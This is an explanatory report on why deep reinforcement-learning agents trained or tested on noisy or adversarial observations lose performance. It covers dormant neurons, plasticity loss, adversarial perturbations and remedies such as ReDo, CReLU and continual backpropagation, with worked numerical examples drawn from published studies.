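# How random and adversarial observations damage reinforcement-learning agents

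## What random input, dead units and loss of plasticity mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the learned parts, and its agents play video games, steer simulated robots and control machinery. These agents depend on observations such as game screens, joint angles and position readings. Real sensors are noisy, and anyone with access to the input can tamper with it. According to one account, random input makes parts of the network stop activating, the network then loses its ability to learn, and it becomes fragile and finally fails. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and the research communities that the terms come from did not always use them in the same sense.

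### How an agent acts and learns

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the agent needs only the present state to make a good decision.

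Many agents also train a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The critic rarely has the true answer to learn from, since the full return only becomes known much later. It learns from a bootstrapped target, which adds the reward just received to the network's own estimate of what follows:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The estimate Q usually comes from a target network, a delayed copy of the critic that keeps the target from shifting at every update. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the copy values the best next action at 50, the target is 50.5. If the critic's current estimate is 48, the gap of 2.5 is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and training pushes the estimate up. The value of 50 is itself an estimate that isn't checked against anything outside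 the network, so any error in it passes into the target and from there into the weights.

Agents often store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it, so they can train on a distorted observation long after it arrived. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) call it arguably the most important hyperparameter for the problems described here.

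Three algorithms recur in this report. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the value of every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its default replay ratio is one update per four steps. SAC (soft actor-critic) suits continuous actions such as joint torques. Its actor network outputs actions, its critic networks estimate their value, and its objective adds a bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied. PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy on data the policy has just gathered, and its objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one round of updates.

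### Four kinds of bad input

Observation noise is a fresh random error added to each true reading the agent receives, typically drawn from a bell curve of some chosen width. The error is unrelated to the network's weaknesses and does not change the environment itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's GPS, whose readings vary while the car stays where it is.

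Uninformative extra inputs are channels of irrelevant numbers added alongside the real readings, which stay unchanged. A perfect policy would ignore these channels and lose nothing, but a learning agent has to find out from limited data which channels to ignore. Until it does, the random numbers affect its activations and its updates.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an observation, computed to make the agent choose badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this formally. An adversary replaces the true state s with another state ν(s), and the agent acts on ν(s) while the environment continues from s. The replacement must come from a permitted set B(s) of neighbouring states, for instance all readings within ε of the truth on every channel. Without such a limit, the adversary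 could hide the observation completely, which would make the problem trivial.

An agent may also face situations that are strange but real, such as an opponent in a game doing something that no opponent did during training. The agent observes the move accurately, and the move changes the actual state of the game. By contrast, altering the pixels of a ball on the screen does not move the ball in the simulator. Robustness to false observations is therefore a different property from robustness to unfamiliar events.

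### How a crafted perturbation differs from noise of the same size

The best-known recipe for adversarial perturbations comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The input is x, the network's weights are θ, the correct answer is y, and J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and adds a perturbation η to x that moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This is fast because it takes only one backward pass through the network.

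Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny changes matter using a linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Zero-mean random changes mostly cancel, so their expected effect on the sum is zero. If all weights have size m, random steps of plus or minus ε typically shift the sum by about ε·m·√n. An Atari agent commonly receives four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so for one linear unit of this size the crafted change is about √28,224 = 168 times as strong as a typical random one with the same limit per pixel. Deep networks are not linear, so the ratio does not carry over exactly, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common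 network designs behave linearly enough for the effect to survive.

Attacking a policy poses a further difficulty because game screens aren't labelled with the correct action. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the trained agent already plays well, so it treats the agent's preferred action as the correct answer y and computes the loss against it. DQN always takes the action with the highest value, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the action, and the gradient is zero. The paper therefore converts DQN's action values into smooth probabilities, but only for the attack. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes the same adaptation.

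### Why noise hides the state

Noisy observations turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. An agent balancing a pole can choose its action from the current angle and speed if it reads them exactly. But when the readings are noisy, an apparent tilt of one degree to the left may come from a pole that leans left, stands upright or leans slightly right. The latest observation no longer contains all the relevant information, and earlier ones become useful because several noisy readings together give a better estimate of the angle than one.

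This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Solving one generally means keeping a running estimate of the hidden state. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, contrast partial observability with noise on actions. If a motor adds random error to every command, we can treat that error as part of the environment's randomness. The outcome is less predictable, but the agent still observes the true state, so the problem remains an MDP.

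An adversary fits this model if it follows one fixed rule, which may include chance. The agent then faces an ordinary POMDP, as the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves. If the adversary can choose the worst perturbation against whatever policy the agent adopts, fixed observation probabilities no longer describe it. The 2020 paper shows that in this setting there may be no single policy that uses only the current observation and is best in every state.

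A lower score under observation noise is not by itself evidence that the network is damaged, because part of the drop comes from missing information. Bordne and Biedenkapp call some drop inevitable whatever the condition of the network.

### Silent units and lost plasticity

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function, most often the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative sum. A dead unit outputs zero on all the data it receives, so it gets no gradient and training cannot directly revive it. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser term, dormant neuron, for a unit whose average activation, relative to its layer's mean, is at or below a small threshold. A dormant neuron may still contribute a little. Both labels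 depend on the data, so a unit that is inactive on one set of screens may respond to another.

Klein and colleagues distinguish dormant units, which are silent, from saturated units, whose output barely changes when their input does. For example, a tanh unit can stay near its maximum of 1 for every input. It is then highly active but carries almost no information, so a count of dormant units would miss it.

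Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a whole layer's outputs vary. It is calculated as the smallest number of singular values of the output matrix that add up to nearly all of their total. When effective rank is low, different states produce similar outputs, and the critic has trouble giving them different values. Low rank and silent units often occur together, though Klein and colleagues regard the causal relation between them as unsettled.

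Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new data or new targets by further training. Klein and colleagues define its loss as how much worse the old network performs after training on a new task than a newly initialised network trained in the same way on the same task. An agent can score well even after losing much of its plasticity, because its score reflects what it has already learned. Conversely, a network with random weights is plastic but plays terribly.

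Value divergence, or TD instability, is runaway growth of the critic's estimates. Bootstrapping makes it possible because an estimate that is too high raises the targets, which then raise the estimates further, and rewards from the environment may be too small or too rare to correct the error. Bordne and Biedenkapp treat it as one mechanism that can cause severe plasticity loss, but a network can also slowly stop learning while its value estimates stay in a sensible range.

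Policy collapse is a severe fall in a learning agent's performance that further training does not reverse, though usage varies. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term when PPO agents' scores sink gradually during training. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) calls a similar decline "performance collapse" and links it to worsening internal representations.

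### Learning agents and frozen agents

An agent is learning while its weights are being updated, and frozen once the updates stop. It can receive bad input in either state. Huang and colleagues distinguish tampering with training data from manipulating inputs to a trained model, and *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise lists attacks at training time and at testing time.

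Noisy observations enter a learning agent's updates both as the critic's input and as the next observation in the bootstrapped target. Each update changes the weights, and the changed weights remain after the noise stops, so noisy input could do lasting harm.

Random input cannot kill units in a frozen agent, however long it continues, because the agent's weights don't change. Noise can push a unit's output to zero while it lasts, but afterwards the unit responds to clean input as it did before. The noise can still make the agent choose a terrible action, and a single such action may be enough to crash a car.

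A recurrent agent computes its internal state at each step from the latest observation and the previous state, so a single odd observation can persist in that state and alter choices long afterwards. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) call this recurrent state contamination in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes similar long excursions after a direct disturbance of the internal state, with all weights fixed. The agent may behave as though it were broken, but clearing the internal state would restore it.

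### The claimed chain, link by link

With these terms the account at the start breaks into four claims:

1. Bad input silences units. This requires a learning agent, and it requires the input to be the cause, since units may also fall silent when training data are clean.
2. Silent units reduce plasticity. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant neurons drive the loss or merely accompany it.
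3. Lost plasticity makes the agent fragile. Fragile can mean unable to learn a task from noisy data, which is the sense Bordne and Biedenkapp study, or easy to mislead once training is over. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other.
4. Fragility leads to failure, whether as a low score, policy collapse or a lost game.

Each of the eight experimental cases tests only some of these links. Showing that an agent fails when given noisy input does not show that dead units caused the failure, because there are other possible causes. The noise may hide information that the task requires, or the critic's values may diverge before many units have died. A crafted perturbation can also make a frozen agent fail when none of its units are dead.

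## Atari agents whose units fall silent during training

Sokar and colleagues coined the term "dormant neuron phenomenon" after tracking neurons in DQN agents as they learned Atari games. They define it as a steady rise in the number of dormant neurons in an algorithm's network throughout training. Their agents' neurons went dormant even though the game screens had no added noise or tampering. The experiments are still relevant to the first two links of the chain because they compare possible causes of dormancy and then test whether dormant neurons make a network lose its plasticity.

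### The dormancy score

A unit's score is its mean absolute activation divided by the average of that figure over its layer:

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) · Σₖ mean|hₖ(x)|]

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i on input x, H is the number of units in the layer, and the means run over a batch of inputs.

Take a layer of four units with mean absolute activations of 0, 0.02, 0.9 and 1.08. The layer's average is 0.5, so the scores are 0, 0.04, 1.8 and 2.16. Two units are dormant at a threshold of 0.1, which Sokar and colleagues used in most tests of their remedy. Only the first is dormant at 0.025, their choice for DQN's default settings. At a threshold of 0, which they used when looking for causes, a dormant neuron is simply a dead unit, at least on the batch in question. (The paper describes the scores in a layer as summing to 1, but by its own formula they average 1.)

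The score measures each neuron's activity relative to the rest of its layer, so it can't detect a proportional drop across the whole layer. If every activation in the example fell to a hundredth of its value, all four scores would stay the same. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons at every batch size they tried, from 32 to 1,024 observations.

### How a single update can kill a unit

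Suppose a ReLU unit has one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs h = max(0, 0.4x + 0.1), so it is active over the whole range. The loss is half the squared error, ½(h − y)², and the learning rate is 0.1. A training example then arrives with x = 1 and a target y of −10.

The unit outputs 0.5, so the error is 10.5. The gradient for the weight is the error times the input, or 10.5, and the gradient for the bias is the same. Each parameter therefore falls by 1.05, the weight from 0.4 to −0.65 and the bias from 0.1 to −0.95. The unit now computes max(0, −0.65x − 0.95), which is zero for every x above about −1.46, so no input between 0 and 1 can activate it. The unit is dead, and later training examples cannot change it, whatever their targets.

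The target of −10 is deliberately extreme, since a ReLU unit can't output a negative number. Several smaller errors in the same direction would have the same effect. In a deep network, the error that changes a unit's weights is passed back from later layers.

Small input noise cannot revive this unit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading of 0 would need an error of almost fifteen standard deviations to reach the active region. With a standard deviation of 1, a true reading of 0.5 lands below −1.46 about one time in forty, and the unit then has an output and a gradient again. The update moves the boundary of the active region back towards ordinary inputs if the target lies above that output, and further away if the target lies below it. Noise this wide would also obscure the reading itself. A dead unit deeper in a network may also recover because the earlier layers keep learning and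 may start sending it different inputs.

### Moving targets and changing inputs

Sokar and colleagues ran DQN five times per game, focusing on Demon Attack and Asterix. The percentage of dead units rose steadily in both games. They found the same trend in DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN designed to learn from less play, and in the actor and critic of SAC.

As an agent's policy improves, it reaches new screens, so its inputs change. Its bootstrapped targets also change as its estimates do. To isolate the effect of changing targets, the team trained an image classifier for 100 passes on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They used the same photographs in two runs, one with the correct labels and one with labels shuffled every 20 passes. The number of dormant neurons fell during training with the correct labels but rose with the shuffled ones, jumping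 sharply at each shuffle.

They then trained an agent offline, meaning on a fixed set of recorded play, so that the policy could no longer influence which screens it saw. Dormant neurons still accumulated, but their number fell when the team replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones. They concluded that moving targets are the primary source of the phenomenon and that changing inputs do not appear to be a major factor.

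Other researchers disagree about how much changing inputs and changing targets each contribute. Klein and colleagues cite an argument by Elsayed and Mahmood that a network should, in theory, be able to handle new labels by adjusting only its output layer, so changing targets have more to do with forgetting than with lost plasticity. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) trained a network on a long series of tasks that used the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. Every image kept its label, yet accuracy fell from task to task and the number of dead units grew. But each new scrambling changes every relation between pixels and labels at once, which is far more drastic than the gradual shift in the screens an agent sees as it improves.

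### What this implies for noisy observations

The offline result shows that units fall silent even without input drift, meaning a change in which screens the agent visits. It doesn't show that drift is harmless, because the study has no run in which an agent's inputs change while its targets stay fixed. It also doesn't show that noisy input cannot silence units. None of the agents received noise, and observation noise of a fixed width differs from drift because it scatters readings around the truth without shifting them over time.

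The result weakens one version of the claimed chain, in which units die simply because the input keeps varying. If noise silences units, it more likely does so through the bootstrapped targets. The noise in a stored transition stays the same each time the agent trains on it, so it affects the target more like a fixed label error than like the reshuffled labels of the CIFAR-10 test. Noise could still do damage if it occasionally produced a very large error, like the target of −10 above, or if it drove the critic's estimates upwards. Only experiments that add noise to a learning agent's observations can settle whether this happens.

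### More updates, more silence

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN at replay ratios of 0.25 (the default), 0.5, 1 and 2. The share of dormant neurons grew with each increase while performance dropped, though they say it is hard to assert conclusively that the two are linked. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter at a replay ratio of 1 reduced dormancy and improved scores, but the percentage of dormant neurons remained high. Klein and colleagues think a high replay ratio amplifies plasticity loss but is not its main cause, since agents with standard settings also lose plasticity on games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders.

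Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant. The researchers compared the dormant units in the last hidden layer with those that had been dormant earlier in training, and the overlap between the two sets increased over time. They also deleted every unit they found dormant, and the agents played as well as before, so the deleted units were evidently contributing nothing and were not about to recover. This comparison doesn't show whether the agents would have played better with working units in their place, because the same units were dormant in the unpruned agents.

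A more direct test of lost plasticity used a DQN agent that had trained on Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant neurons. The team trained this agent's network and a freshly initialised one to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. The fresh network improved continuously, while the old one got worse and its number of dormant neurons kept climbing. This is evidence that a network with many dormant neurons had lost plasticity, but it doesn't show that the dormant neurons were the cause, since 40 million frames of training had also changed other properties of the network, including the size of its weights.

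### ReDo and its results on 17 games

The proposed remedy, called ReDo (Recycling Dormant neurons), runs alongside ordinary training. In the DQN experiments it worked as follows:

1. Every 1,000 steps, compute the score of every unit on a batch of 64 observations.
2. Give each unit at or below the threshold new incoming weights, drawn from the distribution used at initialization.
3. Set the outgoing weights of those units to zero and carry on training.

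Setting a dead unit's outgoing weights to zero preserves what the agent has already learned. The unit contributes nothing before or immediately after the change, so the network's output stays the same. The unit can still start learning because it is now active on some inputs. Its outgoing weights receive a gradient at the next update, and once they are no longer zero, gradients reach its incoming weights too. Scores were lower when Sokar and colleagues tried random outgoing weights, because these change the network's output immediately.

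The tests of ReDo covered 17 Atari games for 10 million frames each, well short of the usual 200 million. At high replay ratios, DQN's performance fell sharply without ReDo, but adding ReDo prevented the fall and even let DQN benefit from the extra updates. The pattern held with a larger network, with rewards summed over three steps before bootstrapping, and with DrQ(ε) on a separate benchmark of 26 games. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed both weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and periodic resets of the network's last layer.

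Recycling the same share of units, but choosing them at random or taking the most active ones, ruined performance, so it matters which units the method replaces. The improvement from recycling dormant units does not prove that dead units caused the earlier decline, because a threshold of 0.1 also includes weakly active units and new weights change more than a unit's activity. Networks two or four times as wide had about the same percentage of dormant neurons as the original and did only slightly better.

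ReDo had a modest effect on the network's representations. In a preliminary measurement on Demon Attack, the effective rank of the 512-unit last hidden layer was 449.2 without ReDo and 470.8 with it.

On simulated robots, dormant neurons were barely linked to performance, and a network could evidently lose many units without its agent failing. Dormant neurons accumulated in SAC agents too, but ReDo did not improve performance at the normal network size. Sokar and colleagues suspect that these networks have more capacity than they need. When they halved the width on Ant, a four-legged robot, the average return was 3,964 (spread 953) without ReDo and 4,472 (spread 648) with it, but those spreads are too large for the difference to be strong evidence that ReDo helped.

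### Losing plasticity without losing units

Silent units do not fully explain why networks lose plasticity. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that networks often lose plasticity without saturated units, a category that includes dead ReLUs.

Researchers trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks built from image classification. The agent saw a picture from one of ten classes and chose a class as its action. In the simplest version, a correct answer earned a reward of 1. Other versions used random labels or rewarded only one of the classes. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers paused training, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to fit random, rapidly varying functions of the same pictures. They counted a network as more plastic if its copy had a smaller remaining error.

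The researchers compared plasticity with four possible causes of its loss: the number of inactive units, the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices and the rank of the features. They reasoned that a true cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction in every task. But each of the four correlated positively with plasticity in at least one task and negatively in another, and all the correlations were weak.

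This rules out the count of dead units as a general explanation, or even as a reliable indicator, but dead units can still be harmful. Lyle and colleagues point out that gradient descent cannot train a network whose units are all saturated, whatever the network could represent in principle. Other influences could also hide a real but limited effect of dead units in some tasks.

In the same paper, a small network memorised random labels for handwritten digits, then received new random labels and continued training. With the default settings of Adam, a widely used optimizer, training diverged and most of the ReLU units died. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Once the network has memorised the labels, its errors are tiny and both averages are close to zero. New labels make the gradient jump, and the numerator adapts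 faster than the denominator, so for a while Adam divides a large number by a small one.

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, usually with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. If the gradient jumps from almost zero to 1 and stays there, after ten steps the averages are about 0.65 and 0.01, and the update is 0.65/√0.01, or about 6.5 times the learning rate. Once the averages settle, the update equals the learning rate. Lyle and colleagues prevented the divergence by making the second average adapt faster and enlarging a constant in the denominator. In reinforcement learning, refreshing the target network can cause a similar jump in the gradient.

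Even with a stable optimizer, plasticity declined. On the random test functions, the error of networks from late in training kept falling, but more slowly and erratically than that of networks from early in training. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. Training can lead a network into a sharply curved region, where a step that reduces the error on one input raises it on another. Design choices that smooth this surface, such as layer normalization, preserved plasticity best in their tests.

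### One unit with hostile targets

Most of this work is empirical, but Farias and Jozefiak supply some theory for the smallest possible case, a single ReLU unit learning to imitate another. Earlier mathematical work fixed the target unit before drawing the learner's starting weights, and gradient descent then succeeds with high probability under mild conditions. Farias and Jozefiak instead let an adversary choose the target after seeing the starting weights. This adversary picks the training target but doesn't change the observations, unlike the attacker behind an adversarial perturbation. The starting weights represent what the unit learned in a previous task, and the target represents a new task that happens to be as difficult as possible.

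A learner with one input can fall silent even without an extreme target like −10. Suppose the learner starts as max(0, x), which is active for positive x, and the target is max(0, −x − 0.1), which is active only for x below −0.1. Wherever the learner is active, the correct output is zero, so training pushes its output down. Wherever the target is active, the learner outputs zero and has no gradient, so it never learns what it should output there.

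Farias and Jozefiak prove that, for any number of inputs, gradient descent can do worse on average than a unit that always outputs zero, however long training runs. A moderate penalty on large weights does not help, but resetting the unit does. If an idealised detector replaces the weights with fresh random ones whenever the unit's average output becomes too low, the average excess loss is at most a constant times d² ln T/T for d inputs and T steps, so it shrinks towards zero as training continues.

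In practice, it is hard to tell a dead unit from one that responds only to rare inputs. ReDo compares a unit's activity with that of the rest of its layer, while Self-Normalized Resets (SNR), which Farias and Jozefiak propose, compares it with the unit's own past activity. SNR resets a unit once its current silence is longer than nearly all the silences its usual firing rate would produce. With a probability cutoff of 1 in 1,000, a unit that normally fires on half of all inputs is reset after ten silent inputs in a row, which have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, just under the cutoff. A unit that normally fires on 1% of inputs is reset after 688.

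Farias and Jozefiak tested SNR on sequences of supervised tasks, not reinforcement learning. In one test, a network had to memorise new random labels for 1,200 handwritten digits 100 times. In the last tenth of the tasks, accuracy under plain gradient descent was 11% with no remedy, 72% with ReDo and 97% with SNR. With scrambled pixels, the two reset methods were much closer, at 83% for ReDo and 85% for SNR.

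A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, gave a different result when trained to predict Shakespeare text with the vocabulary reshuffled for each task. Over the last 50 tasks, its average loss was about 3.0 with either no remedy or SNR alone, 0.31 with a penalty on large weights, and 0.26 with the penalty and SNR together. Farias and Jozefiak explain that a transformer's attention layers have no units of this kind to reset and deteriorated in their own way. This fits Lyle and colleagues' finding that networks can lose plasticity in ways that a count of dead units doesn't capture.

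### Measuring gradients instead of activations

The dormancy score measures how strongly a unit responds, but plasticity depends on whether training can change the unit. According to Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, the strength of a unit's response is a good guide to whether training can change it in a plain ReLU network, but a less reliable one in newer designs.

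Leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of a negative sum, often 1%, where an ordinary ReLU outputs zero. A unit with only negative sums then has tiny outputs and may count as dormant, but it still receives a weak gradient and can recover. Sokar and colleagues had tried leaky ReLU and saw only a slight drop in dormancy, which they took as a sign that the phenomenon is not specific to ReLU. But some of the units they counted as dormant may still have been able to learn. Normalization layers, which rescale activations, and networks that merge several parallel branches also make dormancy a less reliable sign that a unit can't learn.

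Liu and colleagues keep the form of the score but replace a unit's average activation with the average size of its gradient. Their method, ReGraMa, resets units with a low gradient score. They compared it with ReDo on a simulated dog-walking task, using BRO-net, a network with parallel branches and normalization. ReDo missed units that had stopped learning and reset many that were still learning well. On four tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, ReGraMa produced higher returns than ReDo and left fewer inactive units. In an ordinary ReLU network, the two methods performed about equally.

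Low gradients also seem to last. Of 1,000 units with low gradient scores early in training, none recovered without intervention. But the gradient score also has a weakness, since a unit's gradient may be small because the unit already works well. The number of inactive units does not always track performance either. With tanh units, agents using ReGraMa outperformed those using ReDo even though their share of inactive units kept growing.

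### Old solutions as traps for new tasks

*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, preprint, March 2026) proposes the Optimization-Centric Plasticity hypothesis, in which weights that were optimal for an old task can form a poor local optimum for a new one. A local optimum is a point from which every small change makes the loss worse, so gradient descent stays there. The rest of the network then has to work around the trapped weights and may do so by driving the affected units to zero, which would make silent units a by-product of the poor optimum. The hypothesis resembles what Farias and Jozefiak prove for one unit.

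It also implies that lost plasticity depends on the next task. To test this, He trained PPO for 20 million steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The network that estimates the value of states ended up with a high proportion of dormant neurons. He then trained that network on an unrelated problem, predicting the output of an arbitrary formula from its 17 random inputs. It learned about as well as a freshly initialised network. So did a third network, which came from a PPO agent without activation functions and had few dormant neurons.

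This result can be reconciled with the Demon Attack test, in which the old network failed where a fresh one succeeded, if whether a unit is silent depends on the data. The Demon Attack network had to learn new outputs for screens from the game on which its units had fallen silent. The network in He's experiment received entirely new inputs, which may have activated units that had been silent on HalfCheetah. If so, a high count of dormant neurons on one task is poor evidence that the network is damaged for every other task.

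The preprint is labelled "an incomplete version", and its evidence is thin. The two PPO networks differed in their activation functions as well as in their dormant neurons, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy. The preprint also includes a proof that dormancy and zero gradient are equivalent, but the proof assumes a smooth activation function, and ReLU is not smooth at zero. In the experiments the two measures mostly agreed, with exceptions in the first layer of the value network, where some zero-gradient units recovered. The learning curves of Lyle and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the weights were caught in a poor local optimum, the error should stay high, but the error of their networks kept falling slowly.

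## Agents that collapse after long training in changing conditions

An agent can lose many units and still perform well, as the SAC agents of Sokar and colleagues did. Longer training or a changing task can do far more harm, and several teams have trained agents on accurate observations until the agents could no longer learn. These results are the baseline for the noisy cases. If an agent collapses after 20 million steps of noisy training, we can attribute the collapse to the noise only if the same agent does not collapse after 20 million steps without it.

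### Atari games in rotation

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on a repeating sequence of five Atari games. The agent was Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN. It played each game for 20 million frames and kept its weights and replay buffer when it moved to the next. Some experiments ran for 50 days and two billion interactions.

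A low score on returning to a game could come from forgetting or from lost plasticity. To tell them apart, Abbas and colleagues compared each visit with the agent's first visit to that game. An agent that forgot everything but could still learn would start low and climb back to the same level every time. In most games, Rainbow instead learned more slowly on each return and ended lower, and in some it eventually stopped improving. The curves average only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues present them as a demonstration that such failures can happen, not as proof that they always will.

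In the game Alien, the rotating agent's weights changed only 20% as much during the first half of its tenth visit as during the first half of its first. For an agent that played only Alien, the figure was 75%. The rotating agent's training loss was large, so it still had plenty to learn, but its gradients had shrunk almost to zero. In the two hidden layers nearest the output, fewer than 1% of units produced a nonzero value. The earlier layers stayed active, but their gradients have to pass back through these mostly inactive layers.

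The team also tested smaller changes, which did less harm, by rotating an agent through different modes of a single game. These modes alter the rules but keep much of the screen the same. Performance deteriorated in Breakout, most of all in the modes that gave the player extra control over the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, only one mode caused trouble.

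The remedy was a different activation function, the concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which gives every unit two outputs:

CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]

CReLU gives each unit two outputs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so one of them is positive unless z is exactly zero. The dead unit in the previous section computed max(0, −0.65x − 0.95). CReLU would add the output max(0, 0.65x + 0.95), which is positive for every input x between 0 and 1 and lets a gradient through.

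With CReLU, Rainbow matched or exceeded its first-visit performance in all five games. ReLU and CReLU did about equally well when an agent learned a single game from scratch, so CReLU is not better in general. Extra parameters don't explain the result, because a version with fewer parameters also kept its plasticity. This is fairly strong evidence that silent units contributed to the loss of plasticity, since CReLU acts directly on them, although it also changes the next layer's input. CReLU did not prevent forgetting, so the agent had to relearn each game on every visit.

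### A walking robot that stops walking

PPO keeps no large buffer of old experience, but it can fail in a similar way. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to control a simulated ant with eight joints. The reward increased with forward movement and decreased with large actions. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, so the ant had to adjust its gait.

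On average over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, then kept getting worse. Tuning the Adam optimizer's settings helped a great deal, but performance still declined substantially from the third change onwards.

The researchers then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, in 30 runs. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, so runs stopped at that point would have missed the failure. By 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most units had gone dormant, the weights had grown steadily, and effective rank had fallen markedly. Because the environment stayed the same, the only sources of change were the agent's behaviour and the training targets that depended on it.

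A penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularization, softened the decline. But it also made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues got better results with their own method, continual backpropagation, which adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. After each gradient update, add one to the age of every hidden unit and update its utility, a running average of how much it contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w.
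2. Count the units in each layer that are older than a set age, the maturity threshold. Multiply this count by a tiny replacement rate and add the result to a running total for the layer.
3. When the total passes 1, take the mature unit with the lowest utility and reset its incoming and outgoing weights as ReDo does.
4. Set its utility and age to zero, subtract 1 from the total, and carry on.

In one image-classification experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the running total of units due for replacement grew by about 0.005 per update, and the method replaced one unit roughly every 200 updates. The maturity threshold protects new units, which start with a utility of zero and would otherwise be replaced first.

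ReDo scores units only by their activity, whereas continual backpropagation multiplies a unit's activity by the size of its outgoing weights to get its utility. A unit with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights that total 0.01 has a utility of 0.02, while one with an output of 0.1 and weights that total 3 has a utility of 0.3. Continual backpropagation replaces the first unit, even though it is 20 times as active as the second.

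With this method the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps, and few of its units went dormant. The researchers always added a slight L2 penalty in the ant experiments, so the result reflects both methods together. Without the penalty, performance depended heavily on the exact settings. They conclude that sustained learning needs a random component that gradient descent lacks. Their evidence for this is mixed, because L2 regularization adds no randomness, yet it let a network keep improving over a series of at least 5,000 image-classification tasks.

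### How falling rank defeats PPO's clipping

PPO's objective includes a clipping limit that should prevent sudden damage to the policy. For example, if an action has probability 0.5 and turns out better than expected, training raises its probability. With a clipping limit of 20%, that example's gradient becomes zero once the probability reaches 0.6. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues investigated why this limit doesn't stop the collapse.

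One study trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using two activation functions for each robot, and tracked the effective rank of the policy network's last hidden layer. The rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. More passes over each batch of data made the decline start sooner.

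In a fully collapsed agent, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead. The output depended only on constant bias terms, so the agent chose actions almost uniformly at random, with the same probabilities on every screen. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high at that point, so a failing critic did not cause the collapse.

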